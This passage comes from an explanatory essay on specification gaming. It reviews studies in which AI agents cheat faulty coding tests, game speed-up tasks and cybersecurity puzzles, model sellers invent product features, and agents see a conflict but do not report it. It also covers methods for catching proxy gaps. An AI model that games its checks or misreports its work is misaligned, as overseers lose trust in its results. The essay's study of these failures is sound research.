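The circumstances of a task can also affect whether a model games it. *Breaking Bad* (2026) uses 1,774 short narratives that contained no cheating to identify a pattern of activity inside models that corresponds to a task going badly. In one Qwen model, the pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the model cheated, and artificially weakening it cut the cheating rate from 97% to 39%. In another model, GPT-OSS, the pattern appeared in failing attempts whether or not the model cheated. Ozer and Nti report a result consistent with the Qwen finding, from an unplanned analysis of three models. Telling agents that they had repeatedly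 failed raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while threatening to shut them down made no difference. Criticism presumably doesn't much change a model's grasp of what the user wants.

### Incoherent failures

Dragan's argument also depends on models pursuing the wrong target competently, and she says the big risks begin only when they can do this in new situations. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, found that models' failures on hard tasks are often too inconsistent to be the competent pursuit of a wrong target.

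They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a furniture shop owner wants to discount a chair by 10% and asks each of three systems four times to do it.

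| System | Discounts set (%) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0, 20, 0, 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 10, 20, 10, 20 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same amount of error, but A makes the same mistake every time, while B's mistakes vary each time and cancel out on average.

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and software repairs, and generally had each model attempt each problem at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is partly because hard problems take longer, but even on the same problem, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about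 equally accurate.

Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were, if anything, less coherent, though that trend was noisy. A model can become more incoherent without becoming less reliable. If a larger model cuts bias² from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, its error falls from 100 to 20 while its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

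Semantic misalignment looks like system A because it reliably hits the wrong target. If most failures on long tasks look like system B, semantic misalignment accounts for fewer of them than one might fear. A system that wanders off course is also less able to optimize a proxy to an extreme.

But this study could hardly have found semantic misalignment. It measured errors against correct answers and passing tests, which were also what the tasks asked for. In the software tasks, code that passed every test while defeating the tests' purpose would have counted as free of error. Hägele and colleagues address the gap by splitting bias again:

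$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first term is the average distance between what the model does and what its training rewarded. The second term is the distance between what the training rewarded and what its designers intended. The researchers believe this second distance was negligible in their tasks.

In the shop example, $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ would not be negligible if the owner had told system A to maximize this week's revenue and a 20% discount did that. A's error would be 0 measured against revenue but still 100 measured against what she wanted, all of it from $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$. Averaging several of A's answers wouldn't help, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. With ten independent attempts, B's expected error would fall from 100 to 10, while A's would stay at 100.

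Hägele and colleagues worry that as models improve and make fewer errors of other kinds, most of the remaining errors would come from badly chosen objectives. They conclude that reward hacking and goal misspecification deserve relatively more attention. The study is evidence against models steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained them to have, but only weak evidence against models getting better at the wrong thing they were trained to do. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may pursue a goal consistently for longer.

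The same cause can also produce inconsistent results. The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that much apparent incompetence comes from wrongly learned goals. For example, it attributes made-up facts to training that rewards lucky guesses but not admitting ignorance. A model that learned to bluff might give a different wrong answer each time, and its errors would count as incoherent even though the same incentive produced them all. Hägele and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking the commercial models how probable each answer was, so the models could express doubt. The essay reports no experiment of its own, and a bluff can look the same as an honest mistake from the outside.

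### Stating the purpose in the prompt

If models often understand more than they act on, telling them what matters might be enough. After their main experiment, Ozer and Nti tested this by adding an instruction that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, that the agent should leave such a test failing, and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. In a separate condition, they told agents that a human auditor would review every change. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model cheated.

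| Model | No addition | Auditor notice | Priority stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns are based on 60 attempts per model, and the last on 40. When the priority was stated, the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict in 279 of 280 attempts.

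This is the best evidence here for the original objection, because every model did what the user wanted once the instructions were clear. Ozer and Nti conclude that the cheating came from how models resolve an unstated conflict rather than from an inability to comply. But besides explaining the purpose, the added instructions forbade the shortcut and gave agents an acceptable way to finish without passing every test. The experiment can't show which part mattered. If it was the acceptable way to finish, the researchers had partly repaired the stated objective as well as helping the models understand it.

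An older model, OpenAI's o3, responded quite differently. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a replication in which o3 was asked to make a training program faster without changing what it produced. An AI judge found that o3 gamed the task in all ten runs. Forbidding the shortcut by name didn't help, nor did rewriting the whole prompt to make it clearer. A one-line warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut gaming to three runs in ten. Ten runs per version is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

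A model trying to raise its score would behave this way, since disqualification affects the score and an explanation doesn't. This doesn't explain Ozer and Nti's results, where the threat of an audit changed two models' behavior, while a stated rule changed the behavior of all five that had cheated. The results could differ because o3 is an earlier model or because its task offered no credit for reporting a problem.

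Kouremetis and colleagues tested the widest range of models, 22 in all. They gave each model the same cybersecurity puzzles with no rule about cheating, with a plain ban, or with a detailed ban that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. Models tried to cheat on about a third of puzzles with no rule, about a fifth with the plain ban, and under a tenth with the detailed one. The share of puzzles they solved honestly didn't fall. Without a rule, looking up a solution could reasonably have seemed allowed, so the plain ban probably reduced cheating partly by making clear that it wasn't. The cheating that continued under the detailed ban is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

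In the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a direct ban reduced gaming in every model except one that rarely did it anyway. The ban nearly eliminated invalid sales but had less effect in programming tasks with a faulty test. Ozer and Nti's addition later worked perfectly in those tasks. Offering a way to give up on an impossible task greatly reduced gaming in models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect or slightly increased it in the others.

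Researchers wrote all these prompts with the advantage of already knowing which shortcut they were looking for. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect bans to work less well in real use, where people won't know every possible exploit.

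## Finding the gap before it does damage

A ban on a shortcut helps only if somebody knows the shortcut exists. The system's own score won't reveal it, because taking the shortcut raises the score. Google's long-run ad experiments and surveys of what users say they want both provide evidence beyond the score, but the experiments take months, and people can't report harm they haven't noticed. Other methods can find a gap earlier, or find one that nobody thought to ask about.

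### Predicting renewals from the first month

A publisher wants to know whether new headlines will affect how many subscribers renew after a year, but doesn't want to wait that long. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the answer from early signals. The method combines two sets of data. Old records show how subscribers behaved in their first month and whether they later renewed. A new experiment randomly assigns subscribers the old or new headlines and records their behavior in the first month, but none of them has reached the renewal date.

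The publisher uses the old records to estimate how likely a subscriber is to renew, given the early signals $S$ and any characteristics $X$ known beforehand, such as age. If $Y$ is renewal, this prediction is the *surrogate index*:

$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,\;X=x].$$

The publisher then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect of the new headlines is the average index of the people who saw them minus the average index of the people who didn't.

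Suppose the early signals are weekly clicks $c$ and the number of complaints $k$ in the first month, and that in the old records the chance of renewal, in percent, is

$$\mu=60+2c-20k.$$

| Headlines | Average clicks | Average complaints | Predicted retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 | 0.10 | 68% |
| New | 6 | 0.30 | 66% |

Clicks rise by a fifth, but the index predicts that retention will fall by two points. A publisher that watches only clicks would adopt the new headlines.

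The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that the headlines affect renewals only in ways the early signals pick up. Among subscribers with the same clicks, complaints and characteristics, knowing which headlines someone saw must not help predict whether she will renew.

Suppose the publisher tones the headlines down, so that clicks still rise to 6 but complaints stay at 0.10. The index now predicts 70% retention, two points better than with the old headlines. But some readers have quietly decided that the site isn't serious. They click as much as before and don't bother to complain, but they let their subscriptions lapse, which lowers retention by five points. With $\Delta$ for the change in each signal and $\delta$ for the effect that neither signal records, the true effect is

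$$2\,\Delta c-20\,\Delta k+\delta=2-0-5=-3.$$

The index leaves out $\delta$, so it has the wrong sign. The publisher's data could not reveal the mistake, because the first month looks the same whether $\delta$ is 0 or −5. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that their assumptions have no testable implications with these two data sets alone.

The method also assumes *comparability*, meaning that the signals predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the old records. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a shop learned from informative ads that people who click tend to buy. If the shop then tries a clickbait ad, it will get clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time on the website as a second signal would probably reduce the error, since those people tend to leave quickly. But a system rewarded for the index could raise that signal too, for instance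 by spreading the product details over ten pages.

A hidden common cause can make the index misleading even if the signals capture every route. People with more free time may both click more and renew more often. Getting busy people to click more then won't make them renew. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can reverse the result. Suppose 900 subscribers will almost certainly renew and 100 are close to canceling. If a change makes the 900 click much more but slightly puts off the 100, average clicks rise and retention falls.

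Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training program that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In a randomized trial that followed people in Riverside County for nine years, the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey's team set aside Riverside's later results and built an index from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

| Estimate of the nine-year effect in Riverside | Percentage points |
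|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.4 |
| First six quarters, assuming the early effect lasts | 11.7 |
| Index using six quarters of signals | 6.1 |
| Index using one quarter of signals | 1.1 |

The index did well with six quarters because it was built using data from the other places on how strongly early employment predicts later employment. The test was somewhat easier than predicting the future, since those six quarters made up a sixth of the nine-year average. The researchers knew that six quarters were enough and one was too few only because they had the nine-year results. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

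They therefore propose a public library of indices that have already matched long-run results, for later studies to reuse. In a business setting, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also found that after the first month, index-based estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing whom to target by maximizing revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

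### Choosing proxies by their record

A company that has run many experiments can check which early measures used to move with the long-run result. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, turn this into a formula. Let $\Delta^N$ be a change's true effect on the long-run outcome, $\Delta^P$ its true effect on a proxy, and $\hat\Delta^P$ the effect on the proxy that an experiment measures. The quality of the proxy is the correlation, across experiments, between what the company measures and what it wants to know:

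$$\text{corr}(\Delta^N,\hat\Delta^P)=\frac{\text{corr}(\Delta^N,\Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\text{Var}(\Delta^P)}}.$$

The numerator is the proxy's faithfulness, or how closely it follows the long-run outcome when there is no noise. The denominator depends on the proxy's sensitivity, and is large when the measurement noise, $\sigma^2$, far exceeds the amount by which changes typically move the proxy.

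These two qualities often conflict. Suppose clicks have a faithfulness of 0.5 and return visits 0.9, but return visits barely move in a short test. In an experiment with 10,000 people, the ratio of noise to real variation is 0.2 for clicks and 8 for return visits. Doubling the number of people halves each ratio.

| People in the experiment | Quality of clicks | Quality of return visits |
|---|---|---|
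| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small experiment and return visits in the larger ones, so no single proxy is best for every experiment. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine several proxies into a weighted average, with weights that depend on the experiment's size. Two proxies that rise and fall together don't both get large weights, just as an investor wouldn't put everything into two similar stocks. The researchers tried the method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system and report that it compared favorably with several simpler choices.

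Chance can make a proxy look more faithful than it is. If unusually keen subscribers happen to land in the group with new headlines, their clicks and renewals will both be higher, even if the headlines did nothing. Across many experiments, this makes clicks look like a good predictor of renewals. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) suggests revealing the problem by randomly reshuffling who was in which group. This removes any real effects, but the two measures still move together across the reshuffled experiments. One remedy is to split each real experiment's participants in half, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on renewals in the other. Both measurements still reflect the real effect, but they no longer share the same chance differences between groups.

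Sigerson and colleagues base their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, and that elaborate indices are often no better than the short-run version of the outcome, such as return visits this week instead of this year. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

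This is the strongest argument against worrying much about the gap, but the exceptions fall largely where one would expect semantic misalignment. The experts named pricing, games that squeeze players for money, and changes to how a platform judges the quality of its content. The paper collects several cases:

- Facebook removed some quality checks from the ranking of a random group's feeds, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them. After two years they were less active than other users.
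- YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.
- Facebook cut notifications down to the relevant ones. People spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.
- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually came back less often.

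The Bing experiment measured people gradually leaving, which provides evidence missing from the earlier bug. The Facebook ranking test is also closely related to the clickbait question, although it measured activity rather than trust.

A low overall rate of reversals is also less reassuring when an AI system chooses what to try. The 95% describes changes that Netflix's staff thought worth testing. A system that searches for whatever raises the short-run measure will tend to find changes that raise it without improving the long-run outcome. One of the workshop's participants described a human version of this. A team notices that people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 because it now reflects the notification rather than interest.

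The record of past experiments is also lopsided. Companies usually stop a test early if the change is obviously bad, so they have fewer long-run results for harmful changes than for helpful ones. Many companies have too few long experiments of any kind to learn a good proxy from them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, but even a few can show whether a proxy still works.

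### Recovering the objective from a model's answers

These methods require somebody to name the long-run outcome. With a chatbot, developers may not know which behaviors their training rewarded in the first place, since a reward model gives each answer a single number and no reason. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a method called Obj-Disco that tries to express this number in words. It looks for a short list of objectives $o_1,\dots,o_k$, such as "increase response length", and weights $w_i$ such that for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$

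$$\text{reward}(x,y)\approx w_1o_1(x,y)+\dots+w_ko_k(x,y).$$

Developers need copies of the model saved at several points during training. They then build the list one objective at a time:

1. They take 100 prompts and pick the 25 whose rewards the current list explains worst.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed during training and proposes objectives that would account for the changes.
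3. Another model scores the answers on each proposal. The program picks the proposal that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. The program keeps this objective if different AI judges, given only its description, score answers on it in much the same way, and if the scores follow a steady trend over training.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on rewards they built from three known objectives and on several publicly available reward models. Fresh models trained on the discovered lists consistently earned over 90% as much of the original reward as models trained on that reward directly.

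That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it doesn't subtract the reward the model would have earned without training. If an untrained model scores 80 and a fully trained one 100, a useless list would still get 80%. A list can also score high while leaving out a harmful objective, the omission that matters most, because that objective may contribute little to the total reward.

A second, more direct test used a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, the list gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers, and 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Chen and colleagues ran the method 34 times, and an AI judge flagged at least one misaligned objective in 20 of the runs (58.8%). Asking a language model for the whole list at once never produced a misaligned objective.

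So a developer who runs Obj-Disco once has a substantial chance of missing the problem. Three runs would raise the chance of at least one warning to about 93% if the runs were independent. But the results sometimes differ on what the problem is. Another run in the same test listed *reducing* endorsement of illegal activities, with a weight of 0.03, and flagged biased language instead. A developer would have to read the model's answers to find out which description was right. The researchers inspected some answers by hand to confirm the behaviors.

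The clearest sign that the warnings meant something is that they stopped after the model was retrained. After one run flagged detailed descriptions of illegal activity, Chen and colleagues added an objective against helping with illegal or harmful acts and trained the model again. Ten further runs produced no warnings, which would be extremely unlikely if the chance of a warning had stayed at 58.8%.

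People found the results only moderately informative. Participants who saw examples chosen by the method picked the right objective out of four 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Others saw an answer from the original model and chose the most similar of four alternatives. They picked the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, and the one from the model trained on the list written in one go 27.1% of the time. The researchers mostly used small models as proposers and judges to save money, and stronger ones might do better.

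Outsiders can't use the method on most commercial systems because it requires the saved copies and the reward scores. It also describes only what the reward favored, such as longer answers, and someone still has to decide whether people wanted that.

### Reviewing the objective before deployment

The easiest check needs no data. In the TechTarget column *Your AI isn't failing -- your metrics are*, data strategist Bill Schmarzo points out that data teams check whether a metric is accurate but rarely whether it is the right one. He recommends tracing each metric to the result it is supposed to represent. This can reveal metrics that lead to no clear result, and results that an AI system will ignore because they have no metric.

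Suppose a call center plans to have an AI system minimize average call length. A reviewer would start by listing what that objective omits, such as whether the caller's problem was solved, whether she has to call again, and whether she stays a customer.

The reviewer would then ask what could score perfectly and still be unacceptable. A system that hangs up after one second, for example, has very short calls. If the company adds the share of problems solved, as recorded by the system, the reviewer should ask again, because the system could hang up after one second and record the problem as solved. The company might instead count callers who don't ring back within a week, but some of those callers have given up. Each answer shows which measure to add or whom to ask, and the reviewer can stop when the remaining ways to cheat are hard or harmless enough to accept. Schmarzo suggests asking more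 broadly whether the organization would be better off if AI perfectly improved all its metrics tomorrow.

Finally, the company should name a person who can reject the objective, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. If that person writes down beforehand which results would be unacceptable, a later complaint will be harder to dismiss as hindsight.

There is little evidence that such reviews work, and it is mostly indirect. Schmarzo reports no test of his audit. MIT's Project NANDA found that 95% of organizations had seen no measurable return from generative AI, which Schmarzo blames on badly chosen metrics, but he gives no evidence that they were the cause. The questions seem to work well on old cases, where the failure is already known. A reviewer of the health-care algorithm could have pointed out that a very sick patient who can't get to a doctor costs little, but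 we don't know how many reviewers would have thought of it at the time.

Chen and colleagues ran a roughly comparable test when they replaced the open-ended search with a fixed list of possible objectives. They caught a misaligned objective in 8 of 34 runs with a list of 3, and in 15 runs with a list of 15. The longer list did nearly as well as the full method, which succeeded in 20 runs. A longer checklist probably helps, although these samples are too small to settle it. However, a language model drew up the lists after reading some of the trained model's answers, which a reviewer can't do before training. AI reviewers aren't an obvious substitute for people either, because OptArgus was unreliable at finding errors in the objectives of finished programs.

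OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though its expert testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. A better list of questions might have helped them name the problem, but they would still have needed someone with the authority to delay the launch.

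## Keeping the objective tied to its purpose

Someone with the authority to stop a launch still needs a better objective to propose. The obvious fix is to add what the objective left out. Other fixes leave the objective incomplete but change how the system interprets it, how hard the system pursues it, or what the system gains by exploiting the omission.

### Restoring what was omitted

The best evidence that restoring an omitted attribute can work is the health-care algorithm, which became far less biased once its target included predicted health as well as costs. The missing information was already in patients' records, whereas a publisher that wants to include readers' satisfaction in its objective has to start measuring it.

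Suppose the publisher counts complaints per 1,000 visits while an AI system tests new headlines. If the publisher only subtracted points for each complaint, enough extra clicks would outweigh them, as with the recalled cot. The publisher could instead reject any change that adds more than 0.1 complaints per 1,000 visits, but smaller increases could still add up. Twelve changes that each add 0.09 complaints would all pass, and together they would add 1.08. The publisher can prevent this by comparing each new version with last year's headlines instead of last week's. It also needs large tests, because a small one will miss most small increases in complaints.

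Few dissatisfied readers complain, so the publisher might survey readers instead. Since few people answer surveys either, it could train a model to predict each reader's answers from her behavior, then rank articles by predicted satisfaction. But this model is a kind of reward model, so heavy optimization would exploit its errors too.

Real survey answers can mislead too. If 80 subscribers rate the site 8 out of 10 and 20 rate it 3, the average is 7. If the 20 cancel, the average rises to 8. A system that maximizes average satisfaction among current subscribers therefore scores higher by driving away the unhappy ones. Surveying former subscribers would fix this fault. The publisher could also keep one survey out of the objective as a check. But if staff keep choosing whichever version does best on that survey, it slowly becomes a target as well.

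### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. The designer chose the objective with certain situations in mind, so it is strong evidence of what they want in those situations but perhaps no evidence of what they want in others.

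The method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that produce good behavior in the environment they are thinking about, $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the stated objective, and let $\tilde\phi$ describe the behavior it produces in $\tilde M$. The probability that the designer's true objective has weights $w$ is then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

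Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the stated objective, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing objectives. The term $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ is how much she would value the behavior if $w$ were her true objective. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the exponential term over every objective she could have stated.

Suppose a designer is building an agent that books gym classes and is choosing between two objectives. One leads the agent to use the website, and the other leads it to phone the gym every minute. Either way the member gets a place, which is worth 1. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the designer minding the phone calls, which would reduce the value of phoning by 2. If she does mind, the website is worth 1 to her and phoning is worth −1, so with $\beta=1$ she picks the website objective with probability $e/(e+e^{-1})$, or about 88%. If she doesn't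 mind, she picks it half the time. When she picks the website objective, the agent's estimate that she minds rises from 50% to 64%.

Her choice leaves the agent as unsure about canceling other people's bookings as it was at the start, because she was thinking of an environment where that was impossible. An objective that penalizes cancellations would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignores them.

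Now the agent uses software that does let it cancel a stranger's booking. It can wait, which is worth 0.5, or cancel, which gains a place worth 1 but may also incur a penalty of 5.

| Option | If canceling doesn't matter | If canceling costs 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cancel | 1 | −4 | −4 |

A system cancels if it follows its objective literally. A system that maximizes average value also cancels if it assigns only a 5% probability to canceling mattering, because the average value of canceling is then 0.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' system instead chooses the option with the best worst case, so it waits, even though the designer never considered cancellations.

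They tested the method on grid maps that a simulated robot had to cross. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the squares on the later map were lava. In the harder tests the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per square. It still avoided lava better than a robot that took the reward literally. This suggests that the designer needn't name the omitted attribute, as long as it affects the measurements. The method did less well when the robot first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target, since it could then mistake lava for the target.

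These are small problems with simple rewards, and the researchers wrote the faulty objectives themselves instead of studying the mistakes people make. Planning for the worst case also makes a system avoid pleasant surprises. If the gym opened a second class, the booking agent might refuse to book a place because it couldn't rule out that the designer would hate the class. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the real benefit to come from using the system's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

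### When a question is worth asking

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea with a series of queries that ask the designer to compare possible objectives.

Whether to ask depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the user would object to an action, $G$ the gain if she wouldn't, and $L$ the loss if the system goes ahead and she does object. Asking costs $c$ in time and annoyance. If she answers accurately, the expected values are

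$$\text{act: }(1-p)G-pL,\qquad \text{ask: }(1-p)G-c,\qquad \text{do nothing: }0.$$

Asking is better than acting when $pL>c$, and better than doing nothing when $(1-p)G>c$. The table uses $G=10$, $L=100$ and $c=1$.

| Chance of objection | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 8.95 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −45 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | −94.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Asking is the best choice when the chance of objection is between 1% and 90%. If the agent could easily undo the action, so that $L$ was 2, asking would beat acting only when that chance was above 50%. The agent should therefore ask before taking irreversible steps, such as canceling a booking it can't restore, even when an objection seems unlikely.

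The calculation assumes that people read the question. Suppose the chance of objection is 5%, but users who would object click "yes" out of habit 90% of the time. The value of asking then falls to 4, less than the 4.5 from acting without asking. A system that asks about everything can create this habit and lose the benefit of the questions that matter.

The wording of the question matters too. Andrew Bird, the gym member, would have said yes to "Shall I move you up the waitlist?" but probably not to "Shall I cancel another member's place?" However, a system can ask the second question only if it already suspects that the other member matters. Some users would also say yes to the second question, so asking the user doesn't reliably protect anyone else.

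Language models may also detect a problem without raising it, as most of the cheating agents did in Ozer and Nti's coding experiment. The experiment measured reports rather than clarifying questions, so it is indirect evidence that teaching models to detect ambiguity won't be enough if their training rewards finishing the job. A question delays the finished product, and a rater who sees only one reply may prefer a confident guess.

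### Optimizing less

Developers can also optimize a system less strongly for the same objective. They could stop training when answer quality peaks, but they can't observe the peak directly. They can estimate it by collecting new human judgments during training, but this is expensive and doesn't help with faults that people can't see.

Developers can instead penalize a system for departing from ordinary behavior, but they must decide what counts as ordinary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for their cautious robot. When it evaluated routes against its starting position, it tended to stay put if it was very uncertain. Evaluating them against the average conditions it had met in training worked best, probably because the new maps closely resembled the training maps. Staying put is usually safe for a shop, where it might mean keeping last week's prices, but doing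 nothing during a surge could be the worst option for a system that runs a power grid.

A third approach, known as quantilization, is to choose at random among good options instead of taking the best. It would help the editor whose scoring software gives a huge bonus to one draft in 1,000. With 10,000 drafts, about ten are faulty, and one of them gets the highest score.

| Published draft | Chance that it is faulty | Average quality |
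|---|---|---|
| Highest score | nearly 100% | 0.00 |
| Random choice from top 100 | 10% | 1.72 |
| Random choice from top 1,000 | 1% | 1.23 |
| Random choice from all 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Choosing from the top 1% makes any draft at most 100 times as likely as it would be under a random choice. A 0.1% chance of a faulty draft can therefore rise to at most 10%, however large the bonus is. The method's main attraction is that the editor doesn't need to know what the fault is.

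This method gives up some quality, because the best draft would average 2.72 if there were no faults. The risk also accumulates, so an editor who publishes ten drafts this way has a 65% chance of publishing at least one with a fault. The guarantee also depends on the original pool of options. If the gym agent had drawn its options from what members ordinarily do, hardly any would have involved canceling a stranger's place. But if it had generated them by probing the software for weaknesses, many might have, and choosing at random wouldn't have helped much.

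### Making dishonesty cost sales

A platform that hosts AI sellers can't rewrite their objectives, but it can change what earns them money. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose a reputation penalty that depends only on customers' complaints. If a seller has reputation $r$, between 0 and 1, and a share $D$ of complaints, its reputation falls by

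$$P=c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau).$$

The platform does not penalize a complaint rate up to $\tau$, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. The penalty grows with reputation because buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. The researchers use about 0.075 for $\tau$ and 3.6 for $\lambda$. With $c=1$, an honest seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. A seller with a 17.5% rate loses 0.46 if its reputation is perfect and 0.28 if its reputation is 0.5.

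Yang and colleagues tested the penalty in simulated markets built from real product catalogs, where language models wrote the listings. They used four models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3. When competing for sales, the models made up 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when told to be honest.

Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under the new penalty, compared with 91% under a flat one. The new penalty also produced the best combined result for consumers and honest sellers among the policies tested.

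The penalty alone barely reduced the models' fabrication. The researchers then added a note after each drop in reputation, telling the seller to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. The note never mentioned honesty, but its content mattered, because an unrelated note at the same moments had almost no effect.

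A platform might struggle to get this benefit, because the seller's own agent has to receive the reminder. Without the reminder, the penalty can still protect buyers by moving sales away from dishonest sellers, but the sellers keep lying. Fabrication stayed near 50% when every prompt explained the link between fabrication, reputation and sales. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, by contrast, a clear instruction ended the cheating. The agent there had nothing to lose by being honest once the user had said that a failing test was acceptable, whereas an honest seller could still lose customers to a rival.

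Sellers can also try to keep complaints just below the level that is forgiven. A model told to do this misjudged the level, lied far too much and lost its reputation. A seller that calculated perfectly would do better, but could still cause only limited harm as long as misled buyers complained much more often than satisfied ones.

That condition is the penalty's main weakness. Yang and colleagues treat product features like credence goods, yet their method works only if misled buyers notice and complain. If customers never discover that a car repair was unnecessary, a dishonest mechanic is penalized no more than an honest one. A dishonest seller could also file false complaints against its rivals.

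### The effort of steering a feed

Users themselves can try to change a system's payoffs, for instance by refusing to watch videos they don't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. The user in this model has the same reflective and impulsive selves as in the earlier model of the feed. The algorithm maximizes watching time and learns from what she accepts and refuses.

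Suppose she gets a reward of $r_b$ from a useful video and a smaller reward of $r_a$ from a tempting one that holds her longer. If enough other users prefer the tempting videos, the algorithm shows them to her by default. Refusing them teaches it what she wants but costs her $r_a$ each time. This is worthwhile only if she plans over a horizon longer than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}.$$

With rewards of 10 and 8, she has to look more than 5 steps ahead; otherwise her best strategy is to watch whatever the algorithm offers. With rewards of 10 and 9.9, that threshold rises to 100 steps, although she then loses little on each video by watching what it offers.

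Shirali finds that a small button for signaling disinterest can shorten the horizon, as long as pressing it takes a little effort. The button lets the user tell the algorithm what she wants without giving up the current video. If the tempting video keeps her watching twice as long as the useful one and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the horizon in the first example falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button helps least when the content is most gripping. If the tempting video keeps her watching ten times as long, the horizon falls only to 4.85, even if pressing the button takes just 0.5 units of effort.

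This result is theoretical and includes no data from users. It assumes that users know what each kind of video is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. A platform that earns money from watch time may have little reason to offer such a button or act on it. Shirali notes that the platform could lighten the burden by optimizing for something else, such as long-term returns or users' enrichment, but it would have to infer what people value from their behavior.

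### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers can also write down how a model should interpret requests. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, says that models need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026.

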